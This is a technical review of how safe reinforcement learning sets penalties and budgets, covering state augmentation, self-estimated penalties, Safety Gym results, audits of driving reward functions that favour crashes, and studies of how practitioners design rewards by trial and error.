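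An ordinary penalty is the same for the first unit of cost as for the hundredth. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* instead tracks the total cost in each episode and applies no penalty until that total exceeds the budget. At that step it penalizes the agent for all the cost so far, and after that for each further unit as it arises. If the budget is 3 and each muddy tile has a cost of 1, the first three tiles bring no penalty, the fourth brings a penalty of 4λ, and the fifth adds another λ. Each penalty is divided by the discount factor for its step, so a late violation counts as much as an early one.

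The agent's choices have to depend on how much of its budget is left, so the running total is added to the state, which is the *state augmentation* of the title. A robot can then take a muddy shortcut when it has two units left and go around when it has none. An ordinary policy can't make this distinction because its only input is the tile the robot is on.

The paper also derives thresholds for λ. To keep the probability of exceeding the budget at or below p, it is enough that

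λ ≥ (best return without any limit − best return that never exceeds the budget) / (p × budget)

If the two returns are 100 and 80, the budget is 10 and p is 5%, a weight of 40 is enough. The optimal policy must do at least as well as the best policy that never exceeds the budget, so its expected penalty can't be more than 20. Every episode over budget carries a penalty of at least 10λ, which is 400 here, so at most 5% of episodes can exceed the budget. But the designer needs to know the best return of a policy that never exceeds the budget, and computing it is harder than the original problem.

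The method adds nothing for hazards that end the episode. If a single fall exceeds the budget, the running total stays at zero until the fall, so the method reduces to a fixed penalty, with the same sudden switch from one route to another. The paper proves that, for one variant of the penalty, each weight λ corresponds to some permitted level of risk. The reverse doesn't follow, so a designer who wants a 5% risk may find that no weight produces it.

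The rule for calculating the penalty also matters. If an episode ends at 11 against a budget of 10, the original rule gives a penalty of 11λ. Another variant penalizes only the excess, giving a penalty of λ. This variant corresponds to a limit on the average overrun, so a small overrun counts as a small violation.

One of the paper's algorithms also changes the weight λ over time. It starts with a high weight and multiplies it by 0.95 whenever no recent episode has exceeded the budget, down to a fixed minimum. Fourteen reductions roughly halve the weight. When violations occur, the algorithm leaves the weight unchanged, so the starting value has to be high enough. The opposite approach, starting with a small penalty, would avoid discouraging an agent that is still learning, but it permits more accidents early on.

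### A penalty taken from the agent's own estimates

Nangue Tasse and colleagues do without a budget. Their algorithm replaces the reward for entering an unsafe state with a penalty that it calculates from the agent's own value estimates. It keeps four running records, all starting at zero: the lowest and highest rewards so far, and the lowest and highest state values so far. At each step,

1. the agent acts and observes the reward and the next state;
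2. the algorithm updates the lowest and highest rewards;
3. it updates the lowest and highest values, using the estimate for the current state and the reward records;
4. it subtracts the highest value from the lowest, and takes this difference or the lowest reward, whichever is more negative;
5. if the next state is unsafe, it substitutes this number for the reward;
6. the agent learns from the result in the usual way.

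If the value estimates have ranged from −3 to 8 and no reward has been below −1, the agent receives a reward of −11 for entering an unsafe state. This rule adapts the Minmax penalty, using the gap between the lowest and highest value estimates in place of the range of rewards multiplied by the longest average episode length. It leaves out the division by controllability, which equals 1 in a deterministic environment where the agent can reach a safe goal. In random environments, Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect accidents to lower the value estimates and so increase the penalty.

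That doesn't always happen. In the earlier choice between a short path with a 5% risk of death and a safe path of ten steps, the penalty had to exceed 50 to make the safe path optimal at a step cost of 0.5. The highest value in that example is 9.5, for the state just before the goal. Even the risky states have positive values, because 95% of attempts succeed, so the lowest recorded value is around −0.5. The algorithm therefore sets a penalty of about 10, or somewhat more if early estimates were pessimistic, and the optimal policy still takes the risky path.

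The penalty P can also grow without limit. Suppose that from some state the agent hits the hazard with probability q whatever it does, and that other rewards there are negligible. The value of that state approaches −qP, and the algorithm then raises P to the highest value plus qP. If the highest value is 10, P settles at 20 when q is 0.5 and at 100 when q is 0.9. When q is 1, as for a robot moving too fast to stop, P keeps growing. The recorded values also never relax, so one bad estimate from the network can raise the penalty permanently.

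Starting from zero, however, makes early accidents less likely to discourage the agent from trying, because the penalty is small while the agent has learned little and grows with its value estimates.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim more for the 2026 version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*. They say the rule works with any base algorithm and adds no settings that need tuning, and they report safe policies in complex continuous control tasks. The penalty still depends indirectly on existing settings, such as the discount factor. For an agent that earns 1 point per step forever, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces the value of a safe state from 100 to 10, and the penalty shrinks with it.

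### The Safety Gym comparison

The main experiment of the 2023 version uses Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019. A small robot uses distance sensors to find a goal among hazards, and the goal moves each time the robot reaches it. The robot earns reward for reaching the goal and for moving towards it. Nangue Tasse and colleagues changed the task so that any collision with a hazard ends the episode with a reward of −1, which they say makes the task much harder.

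The researchers compared four agents: ordinary TRPO, TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, the related algorithm CPO, and TRPO with the self-estimated penalty. Each ran with ten random seeds and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The two constrained agents, CPO and TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, had a cost budget of zero, which gave them their best results among the budgets tried.

The first three agents reached similar returns and continued to collide often. Their episodes were short, which suggests that they had learned to collect reward quickly at a high risk of crashing. The agent with the self-estimated penalty failed far less often and still learned to reach the goal, but its returns were lower. In a simpler task with one large pillar, run with five seeds, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones had little effect on its failure rate.

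Ending the episode at a collision suits the new method, which covers only terminal unsafe states, better than it suits the constrained methods. In the usual version of such tasks, an agent can accumulate many units of cost in an episode and learn from all of them, but in the modified version it collides at most once. Under the plain multiplier formula, one collision per episode raises λ by only η, compared with 50η for an episode with 50 units of cost, so a learning rate chosen for the usual task could be much too low. Rescaling the updates would reduce this problem, and a record of the multiplier during training would help show whether it occurred.

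The zero budget also violates an assumption that Belouadah and colleagues make, one common in such proofs, that some policy keeps its cost strictly below the budget. No policy can do that when costs can't be negative. The multiplier can then never fall, and it rises a little after every accident, even if the agent is nearly perfect. Still, Nangue Tasse and colleagues did try other budgets, and a designer who wants as few collisions as possible has a good reason to choose zero.

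Belouadah and colleagues trained a similar robot on the usual navigation task with a cost budget of 25. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier ended under the budget, with an average cost of 22. The two results aren't directly comparable because the base algorithm and the benchmark version differ, but multipliers clearly don't fail at this kind of task in general.

More importantly, the experiment did not test TRPO with a fixed penalty of 10 or 100. Ordinary TRPO received only −1 for a collision, which is small compared with what a robot can earn by reaching several goals. The experiment therefore can't show whether the improvement came from adapting the penalty or from using a larger one.

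### Fixed against adaptive weights

The lava grid experiment comes closer to such a test, because Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared the self-estimated penalty with fixed penalties from 0 to 5. They concluded that the self-estimated penalty balanced failures and learning time well. It saved the designer from searching for a good fixed penalty, but that search took little compute in such a small world, and some fixed penalties in the range did about as well as a designer could want.

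Belouadah and colleagues tested twelve methods on nine tasks, with a budget of 25 and five seeds per method. The table shows five of the methods. IPO uses a logarithmic barrier with a fixed weight, PPO-Lag is PPO with an ordinary multiplier, CPPO-PID adds PID control to the multiplier, and EPO uses a separate network to set the penalty. CSPO is their own method.

| Method | Tasks over budget | Highest average cost | Return on point-robot navigation |
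|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 8 of 9 | 34.7 | 23.4 |
| PPO-Lag | 4 of 9 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| CPPO-PID | 4 of 9 | 32.7 | 6.4 |
| EPO | 1 of 9 | 25.2 | 20.2 |
| CSPO | none | 24.5 | 23.8 |

The fixed barrier exceeded the budget most often, and its high return on the navigation task came with a cost of 27.5. Some of the other overruns were tiny. PPO-Lag's average cost on the humanoid task was 25.5, which hardly counts as a failure because the limit is a somewhat arbitrary round number. PID control didn't reduce the number of overruns, and it lost most of the return on the navigation task.

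These results favour adaptive weights, but the methods differ in more than how they set the penalty. Belouadah and colleagues also chose α for their own method by task type, using 0.85 for running and 0.3 for navigation. Even so, CSPO wasn't always the best. On the half-cheetah, it returned about 2,008 and FOCOPS returned 2,871, and both stayed within the budget.

An adaptive weight can also help an agent that learns only from recordings. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, train a policy to imitate a large set of successful but partly unsafe demonstrations, with a few clearly unsafe ones as a warning. The recordings contain no rewards or costs, so a model first learns to estimate cost by comparing the two sets. The weight on that cost is

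α = ᾱ / average of exp(Q_data − Q_policy)

where Q_data is the estimated long-term cost of the recorded action, Q_policy is the same for the action the policy would choose, and ᾱ is a base weight. If the policy's actions are 1 unit costlier than the recorded ones, α is 2.7 times the base weight. If they are 1 unit cheaper, it is 0.37 times the base weight. At a difference of 3 units, the factor is already 20, so the scale of the cost estimates matters a great deal, and the designer still has to choose ᾱ.

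On six tasks with five seeds each, the method learned safer policies than four other methods while keeping similar returns. Burnwal and colleagues reported a nearly 2.8-fold advantage over the best of the four. Because those methods differ in how they learn what is unsafe, we can't tell from this comparison how much the adaptive weight contributed. Removing one part of the cost model's training made the policies noticeably less safe, which suggests that a good estimate of cost matters at least as much as a well-chosen weight.

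### What a budget means

Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to formulate safe exploration. The main argument for it is that a designer can explain and defend a limit on violations. An engineer can check whether an agent falls no more than once in 20 episodes, and a regulator can dispute that limit, but a penalty of 35 doesn't describe anything in the world that they could check or dispute.

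A budget also sets the same limit when the other rewards change. If the designer raises the robot's step cost from 1 to 1.2, the penalty needed to keep it away from the edge rises from 32 to about 40, so a fixed penalty of 35 that used to work is now too small. A 5% budget can stay as it is, and the algorithm can adjust the multiplier without the repeated training runs that Ramirez and colleagues object to.

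Many budgets have no such justification. Belouadah and colleagues used a budget of 25 for all nine of their tasks, and Hazra and colleagues used 25 in all their main experiments. If each unsafe step counts as 1 against the budget and an episode has 1,000 steps, this allows an agent to spend 2.5% of its time in danger. The convention is useful for comparing algorithms, but nobody derived it from how much harm a hazard does or how fast an ant should run.

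Constrained methods also have settings that affect the result but have no meaning outside training, such as the multiplier's learning rate, its starting value and the α of CSPO or IP3O. The designer can tune these settings until the agent stays within the budget, whereas a fixed penalty provides no such target. But an oscillating multiplier can leave an agent within the budget at one checkpoint and over it at the next, so the designer has to test the final policy separately.

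The most serious objection is that a budget usually limits average cost. Nine episodes with no cost and one with a cost of 250 average 25, which meets a budget of 25. If the costly episodes all come from one difficult map, the agent is unsafe on that map however well it does elsewhere. State augmentation applies the budget to each episode, so it penalises the one bad episode. Zhang and colleagues use separate multipliers to address violations at individual states. Both methods act through training, and neither blocks a dangerous move by a trained agent.

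A hard override does prevent it, as long as the override works. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained agents to balance a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a simple quadrotor while updating their controls as rarely as possible. Before each action, a safety layer predicts the next state. If the prediction crosses a threshold, a conventional backup controller takes over and returns to the shortest update interval.

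They compared the agent with the override to one that had the same safety condition as a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier agent's average interval between updates was 21–52% shorter, and its hard violation rate still reached 35% at its best checkpoint. The agent with the override was safer and more efficient, probably because it could explore long intervals while the backup controller caught its mistakes. Removing the override shortened the intervals and made balancing less steady.

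The agent still received penalties alongside the override. It lost 100 points each time the safety layer stepped in and 1,000 if an episode ended in a violation, while balancing well earned it a few points per step. These fixed penalties worked with DQN, but PPO did badly on the pendulum at every setting tried. Haroon and colleagues suggest that an algorithm with a memory, such as DQN, can learn more from rare, large penalties.

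The override also relies on more inputs than the methods it is compared with, since it needs a backup controller and a model that accurately predicts the next state. Engineers can supply both for these tasks, which all consist of balancing around a known position. For a more complex quadrotor, the mathematical guarantee for the backup controller no longer held at the chosen update interval. The trained agent never triggered the override in that task, so its good record is evidence about the learned policy but doesn't test the backup controller.

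## Audits of published driving rewards

Reward functions in driving research show which penalties designers choose when they want an agent that can drive. Knox and colleagues collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, published up to 2020, and examined ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its rewards, discount factor, time step and the events that end an episode, so Knox and colleagues got the missing details from the researchers. In one task a collision appeared to be impossible, which left nine reward functions to score.

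### From three drives to kilometres per collision

The audit compares the returns of a successful trip, a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would put the successful trip first and the crash last. If a reward function gives the same order, it has a break-even risk q between setting out and staying parked. At this risk the car completes (1 − q)/q trips for every crash and also covers half a trip before crashing, so

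kilometres per collision = ((1 − q)/q + 0.5) × trip length

If a 10 km trip returns 100 when it succeeds and −900 when it ends in a crash, and staying parked returns 0, then driving and parking have the same average return when the crash probability per trip, q, is 100/1,000, or 0.1. At that rate, the car completes an average of nine trips per crash. Counting the crashed trip as half a trip, it drives 9.5 × 10 = 95 km per collision. A car that crashes less often than that gets a higher average return by driving than by staying parked.

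A break-even point of one collision per million kilometres corresponds to about 100,000 completed trips per crash. With a reward of 100 per trip, a crash would need a return of about −10 million. A value of −900 is too small by a factor of 11,000.

The human crash rate depends on which crashes and roads one counts. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of driving in San Francisco. With the rewards in the example, matching these figures would require crash values of about −8.3 million and −250,000, respectively.

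### Seven rewards that favour the crash

The table shows the returns that Knox and colleagues estimated for each task.

| Task | Penalty for a collision | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Turning at an intersection, 2018 | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
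| Town driving in CARLA, 2017 | up to 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving with imitation, 2018 | 50 or 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Highway, 2019 | 10 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Town driving with a motion planner, 2020 | 50 | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| Town driving, end to end, 2020 | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Racing game, 2018 | none | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

This report corrects the crash value that Knox and colleagues published for driving through a crowd. They give −515.71, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, which also reproduces their published break-even probability.

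In seven of the nine tasks, the car gets a higher return by crashing halfway than by staying parked. In the other two, staying parked gets the higher return, but driving can still beat it even with very frequent crashes. Driving and staying parked give equal returns at one collision per 1.02 km in the crowd task and one per 0.11 km in the intersection task.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues took the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age. American law lets teenagers drive sober but not drunk, so the crash rate society tolerates should lie between the two. The strictest of the nine reward functions, for driving through a crowd, still allowed about 2,000 times the estimated crash rate for drunk teenagers.

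The crash scores so well because, under most of these rewards, the car continuously earns points for speed or distance. In CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the 2017 reward was 1 point per metre, and a collision that wrecked the car deducted only as many points as the car earned by driving 0.02 mm. On the highway, the car earned about 684 points for half a kilometre of good driving and lost 10 for a collision. The penalty would have had to exceed 684 points to make the crash score worse than not driving, and twice that on a trip twice as long.

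Knox and colleagues also found reward shaping in 13 of the 19 publications, meaning bonuses or penalties for particular ways of driving, such as a bonus for overtaking or a penalty for changing lanes. Eight of these were among the ten they examined closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the reward for outcomes. Only three of the eight reported returns. Without returns, a reader can't tell whether a trained car crashed because it had learned badly or because its rewards made crashing worthwhile.

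### How far the audit reaches

Success has the highest return in all nine tasks, so a car that can drive safely is still rewarded most for doing so. The low penalties matter when some risk is unavoidable or the road is blocked. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a car stuck behind an obstacle may crash into it because waiting is penalized more. The roundabout reward has this flaw, since a blocked car loses 50 points by waiting until the 50-second limit but about 11 by driving into the obstacle.

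The break-even figures depend on what the audit assumes about parking. At the intersection, a parked car loses 1 point over a 20-second time limit. With the 60-second limit that the researchers used in other scenarios, it loses 3 points, and the break-even point falls from 110 m per collision to about 50 m. If staying parked carried no penalty, the break-even point would rise to about 260 m. Removing the penalty has a bigger effect on driving through the crowd, where even a successful trip returns −31, so the car would never set out.

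The turn at the intersection is only about 20 m long, so a crash rate per turn describes the car's incentive better than a distance per collision. One collision per 0.11 km means a crash on about one turn in six.

Knox and colleagues don't discount the returns, although nearly all the publications used discounting in training. Discounting doesn't necessarily make a reward function look safer. In the town-driving task with imitation, the discount factor was 0.9 per tenth of a second. A crash 30 seconds away then subtracts almost nothing from the return, while the first seconds of driving at 60 km/h add about 600 points.

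The human baselines are also rough, because police reports miss many minor bumps, whereas a simulator can register every contact. The racing game was not meant to represent a real road, but without it, six of the remaining eight reward functions still favour the crash. These uncertainties are all much smaller than a factor of 2,000.

### The case for a lenient penalty

A designer might answer that a realistic penalty would teach the car not to move. Early in training this is correct. With a reward of 100 for a successful trip and nothing for parking, driving is worthwhile only if the loss from a crash is below

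100 × (1 − q) / q

where q is the share of trips that end in a crash. For a beginner that crashes on half its trips, the limit is 100. It rises to 900 at one crash in ten trips and 9,900 at one in a hundred. At a crash value of −10 million, the car does better to stay parked until it crashes less than once in 100,000 trips.

Knox and colleagues accept that a car could get stuck this way, but they don't recommend a permanently small penalty. The penalty a learner can tolerate depends on how well it drives, so a value that suits a beginner is too lenient later. The reward function is supposed to define good driving, and that definition shouldn't change with the driver's skill. They suggest either starting from a policy that already drives well or starting with a small collision weight and gradually raising it to its true value. The temporary reduction counts as reward shaping, and it no longer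 affects the optimal policy once the weight reaches its final value.

This answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues don't test either method and leave a demonstration to future work. The starting policy may also have to be very good. A car that crashes once in 1,000 trips would still get a higher return by parking if the penalty for a crash were 10 million.

Rare, large losses also make estimates of the average return noisy. If one trip in 100,000 ends in a crash and each crash loses 10 million points, estimating the average return with a standard error of 10 points takes about 10 million trips, or 100 million km. No test fleet could repeat that after every policy update. In the simulator that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built, driving costs less than $5 per million km, so one estimate would cost less than $500.

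### Pricing outcomes in money

A designer who increases a penalty gradually still has to choose its final value. Knox and colleagues propose measuring every outcome in money. The return of a drive would be the expected change in net profit, added up over everyone the drive affects. Fuel, delays, repairs and injuries would then have the same unit, so the designer wouldn't need to invent weights to combine them.

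Governments put a price on small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation used a *value of statistical life* of $11.6 million in 2020. At this value, reducing someone's risk of death by one in a million is worth $11.60. A car should therefore slow down if that reduces the risk by one in a million and costs its passengers and other road users less than $11.60 in lost time.

The break-even distance per collision depends on how serious the collisions are. Suppose a 10 km trip is worth $20 and one collision in a hundred kills someone. Ignoring all other damage, a collision costs $116,000 on average, so the break-even point is about 58,000 km per collision. If every collision killed someone, it would be 5.8 million km. A training simulator can't apply such prices properly if it treats a dented bumper and a death as the same event.

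The value of statistical life also describes only what people will pay to reduce small risks; few would accept certain death for $11.6 million. A passenger may accept a small risk for a faster trip, but adding up the money doesn't settle whether it is fair to impose that risk on pedestrians, who don't get the trip. Injuries need separate prices that cover pain and lasting disability as well as medical bills.

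Even ordinary driving outcomes are hard to convert into rewards. The penalties for breaking traffic law include fines, lost time and prison, but they leave out harm to other people. Distance travelled is a poor measure of what a passenger gains, as Knox and colleagues show by comparing two taxi services. One always stops halfway to the destination, while the other completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both cover the same share of the requested distance, but most passengers would prefer the one that cancels.

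Abouelazm and colleagues found little interest in this approach by 2024. The reward functions they reviewed consistently left out economic costs, including fuel. Most added their terms together, and others used hand-tuned weights. Apart from the checks that Knox and colleagues propose, the review found no comprehensive framework for validating a reward function.

### Penalties that grow with impact speed

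The simplest collision penalty is the same for a scrape in a car park as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Abouelazm and colleagues describe several ways to distinguish such collisions. Some designers set the penalty by what the car hits, as in the 2018 town-driving reward, which subtracts 100 for vehicles and pedestrians and 50 for other objects. Others use the damage computed by the simulator, but damage is very hard to measure on a real road.

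Impact speed is easier to measure. The reward function for navigating through a crowd subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision, where v is the speed at impact in metres per second. The squared term makes physical sense because a car's kinetic energy also grows with the square of its speed. The penalty is 500 points at a standstill, 25,500 at 5 m/s and 100,500 at 10 m/s.

A collision penalty that grows with impact speed gives the car a reason to brake even when it can no longer avoid a crash. With a flat penalty, a car that is certain to crash gains nothing by slowing down, and if it also loses points for every second of driving, it may score higher by speeding up.

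Scaling the penalty by speed doesn't make it large enough. If the other returns in the crowd task stay the same, an impact at 10 m/s (36 km/h) raises the break-even point only to about 45 km per collision. A designer has to choose both how the penalty grows with speed and how large it is relative to the reward for a trip.

A penalty for collisions alone also fails to distinguish a near miss from a safe drive. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend adding a continuous penalty based on risk, for example one that grows as the *time to collision* shrinks. Time to collision is the time until two vehicles would hit each other if they kept moving as they are. Like the penalty for walking beside the pit, the risk penalty is reward shaping. If it stays in the final reward, it also discourages harmless manoeuvres that bring vehicles close together.

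### Randomised weights in recent systems

Several driving systems from 2025 and 2026 train with a range of penalties. Gigaflow, the simulator of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, uses *self-play*, in which one neural network controls all the traffic. Each simulated driver gets its own random reward weights, which the network receives as input, so the incentive to avoid collisions varies from weak to strong. The collision penalty is larger for high-speed impacts. After training, a user can select cautious driving by setting the appropriate weights.

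Gigaflow offers another way to avoid training a car that won't move. It trains the network on drivers with different penalty sizes, so those with small penalties can keep practising while the network also learns what to do when penalties are large. Gigaflow also turns off the penalty for elapsed time while a car is stationary, so waiting at a blocked junction doesn't add to the incentive to crash.

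With reward weights that put safety first, Gigaflow's trained drivers averaged over 3 million km between incidents. This isn't comparable to the figure for human drivers, which is several times lower, because Gigaflow's drivers were in simulation, surrounded by copies of themselves that also put safety first. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) shows that the surrounding traffic matters. Its self-play drivers had low at-fault collision rates among cars like themselves but did much worse among cars that followed a standard traffic model.

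Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, publish enough numbers to repeat the audit on a recent system. They trained cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia. A car earns 0.25 points per waypoint, and waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit. A collision with another vehicle subtracts C × (1 + 0.1v) points, where C is a random weight between 0 and 1 and v is the speed in metres per second.

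At the largest weight and a speed of 50 km/h, a collision subtracts 2.39 points. Driving earns 0.05 points per second, so a collision cancels the reward for about 48 seconds of driving, or 0.66 km. If parking returns roughly zero, driving breaks even with parking at one collision every 0.66 km. This distance falls between those for the two strictest reward functions in the older audit. The small bonuses for speed and lane position hardly change it. Sisask and colleagues count the value of future driving beyond the end of an episode, but this doesn't move the break-even point as long as the risk per second is constant.

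The trained cars drove far more safely than this break-even point requires. In 63 staged encounters at intersections and roundabouts, they had no collisions. A car can usually avoid a collision by slowing down briefly, which loses much less reward than staying parked, so even a small penalty can be enough to discourage collisions.

The effect of the weights supports this explanation. Cars with a small penalty for hitting the edge of the road hit it more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 did not reduce the rate further. Sisask and colleagues suggest that cars gain little from hitting the edge unless the weight is very small. Low collision weights also had a clear effect. At least one car had a collision weight below 0.1 in 49% of collisions, compared with about 19% of randomly chosen pairs.

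The experiment didn't test weights close to those needed for one collision per million kilometres, and Sisask and colleagues consider the remaining collision rate too high for real roads. Their best model collided in 2.2% of short scenarios based on recorded traffic, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow. The two systems differ in network size, maps and training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from rewards.

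A larger penalty wouldn't fix every dangerous behavior. Some of the cars avoided the penalty for running a red light by crossing into the oncoming lane, where the simulated stop line didn't reach, and a larger penalty would have increased the incentive to do so. These detours accounted for about 16% of the 110 traffic-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected.

Designers who randomise the weights have to choose a range for each penalty instead of a single value, and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* notes that they must search for a good distribution. The extra variety may also make the task harder to learn. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) counts a drive as successful only if the car reaches its goal without a collision, so a car can't score well by hardly moving. Drivers trained with Gigaflow-style random weights scored 94.7%, lower than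 drivers trained by ordinary self-play with fixed weights.

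## How designers choose the numbers

In the driving audit, the designers for eight of the 19 publications also told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their penalties. All eight had followed much the same process. They added up several weighted terms, trained a car, watched it drive, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This trial-and-error reward design is common well beyond driving.

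Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two American universities, all of whom had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two (92%) had refined their latest one by trial and error. Fifteen had started from someone else's reward function, and only ten from a stated performance objective. To judge the result, 18 watched the trained agent, while two scored example trajectories. The audit used trajectory scoring, which requires no training, to find rewards that favour a crash.

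A survey of 24 volunteers can't establish an exact rate, but practice elsewhere looks similar. *A selected review on reinforcement learning based control for autonomous underwater vehicles* (2019) reports that designers in that field usually choose weights empirically, and that a small change in them can greatly alter what the vehicle learns.

### Reward functions that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues tested whether a reward function that works well in one training setup also works in another. Their task, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. After drinking, it has a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty again. The agent's true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry, whatever rewards it receives in training.

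A reward function for this task has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues drew each number from nine values between −1 and 1, discarded combinations that obviously reward the wrong behaviour, and tested 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and repeated the experiment. They also used 107 reward functions, written by people in the observation study described below, to compare Q-learning, PPO, A2C and DDQN, a later version of DQN.

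| What changed | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO or Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that both setups rank the reward functions in the same order, and 0 would mean the rankings are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.07, a reward function that beats another at a discount factor of 0.99 has only about a 54% chance of beating it at 0.8.

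Some of these reversals have nothing to do with learning, because the discount factor can change which policy is optimal. One reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.1 for being hungry only, 1 for being thirsty only and 0.5 for neither. It did well at a discount factor of 0.99 and badly at 0.5. On a 6-by-6 grid the food is at least five steps from the water, so at 0.5 a meal is worth only about 0.03 points to an agent that has just drunk. The agent loses about 0.1 points more by walking there than by staying thirsty, so the optimal policy is never to drink. The learning rate can't change the optimal policy, yet the rankings at the two learning rates were almost as unrelated as those at the two discount factors.

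The largest difference between algorithms was for a reward function that scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, out of a possible million steps. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The original gap was partly luck, as one would expect of the largest of many gaps, but DDQN still scored about nine times as high. Luck also weakens the correlations in the table, since each score is an average of only ten agents, so they probably understate how transferable reward functions are.

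Hungry Thirsty has no accidents, so it bears on safety penalties only by analogy, but it applies more directly to comparisons between algorithms. If a designer tunes a penalty with one algorithm and then tests a second on the same reward function, the first has an unfair advantage. Knox and colleagues suspect a similar problem with training time, because designers probably tune on short runs and then train the final agent for longer. Someone who copies a published penalty, as many of the survey's respondents may have done, is also using a value tuned for the original designer's setup.

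### Thirty designers at work

For the observation study, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour each to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could. Most were doctoral students, and all had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course on it. They chose the four rewards, the algorithm and its settings, and explained their thinking aloud as they worked. Participants whose agents ranked in the top ten earned a bonus.

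Participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average. Nearly all participants (97%) added shaping, such as a reward for quenching thirst, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone.

Booth and colleagues then calculated the optimal policy for each submitted reward function. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions specified the right task. With them in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 16 participants (53%) had submitted a reward function whose optimal policy was wrong on some maps. The positions changed at random each time a participant trained a new agent, and a third of the possible placements use opposite corners. Someone who trained three agents therefore had about a 30% chance of never seeing opposite corners, and so of missing any fault that appeared only there.

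The study also found that participants overfitted, choosing a reward function that suited one training setup at the expense of others. Of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was right on the easier maps, 15 (68%) overfitted. One of them tried a reward function that scored about 138,000 with DDQN, then submitted another that scored about 1,000.

The 68% figure for overfitting is less reliable than the 53%. Booth and colleagues counted a participant as overfitting if any reward function they had rejected beat their final choice by 20,000 points, or four steps per episode, with any of three standard algorithms. A participant with three rejected reward functions therefore had nine chances to exceed that margin. Someone who picked a final reward function at random would often have met this definition too.

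### Rating moments instead of adding them up

Most participants (83%) set the rewards by asking how good or bad each state was. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over an episode. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid reward functions, because a training algorithm maximises the total reward.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was the best state and gave it a reward of 1. Being both was the worst and got −1. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35. The optimal policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking of individual states seems reasonable.

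Suppose the food is nine steps away and the agent gets there before it is thirsty again. It earns 2.7 points on the walk and about 9 points while eating, then loses 0.35 when thirst returns and 9 walking back hungry and thirsty. The round trip yields 2.35 points in 28 steps, while drinking for 28 steps yields 8.4. The penalty for being hungry and thirsty, the worst state, was meant to push the agent towards food, but the agent mostly incurs it on the way back.

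Comparing a safety penalty with the reward for a single step can also make the penalty too small. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 0.1 points per step at full speed and 0.05 at half speed, and loses 10 points for each shelf it knocks over. The penalty looks severe because it is 100 times the full-speed reward for one step. Over 1,000 steps, however, a fast robot earns 100 points and a slow one earns 50, so the fast robot can knock over four shelves and still finish 10 points ahead of a slow robot that hits nothing.

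Designers who know that rewards accumulate can still make this mistake. One participant warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 points for that state. With food and water in opposite corners, the optimal policy under that function was to stay at the water.

### Why there is so little guidance

Sutton and Barto's textbook is the standard introduction to the field, and Knox and colleagues counted four paragraphs in it on designing rewards when no performance measure is available. Detailed advice is scarce partly because the size at which a penalty changes what an agent learns depends on the probabilities in the environment, which designers seldom know.

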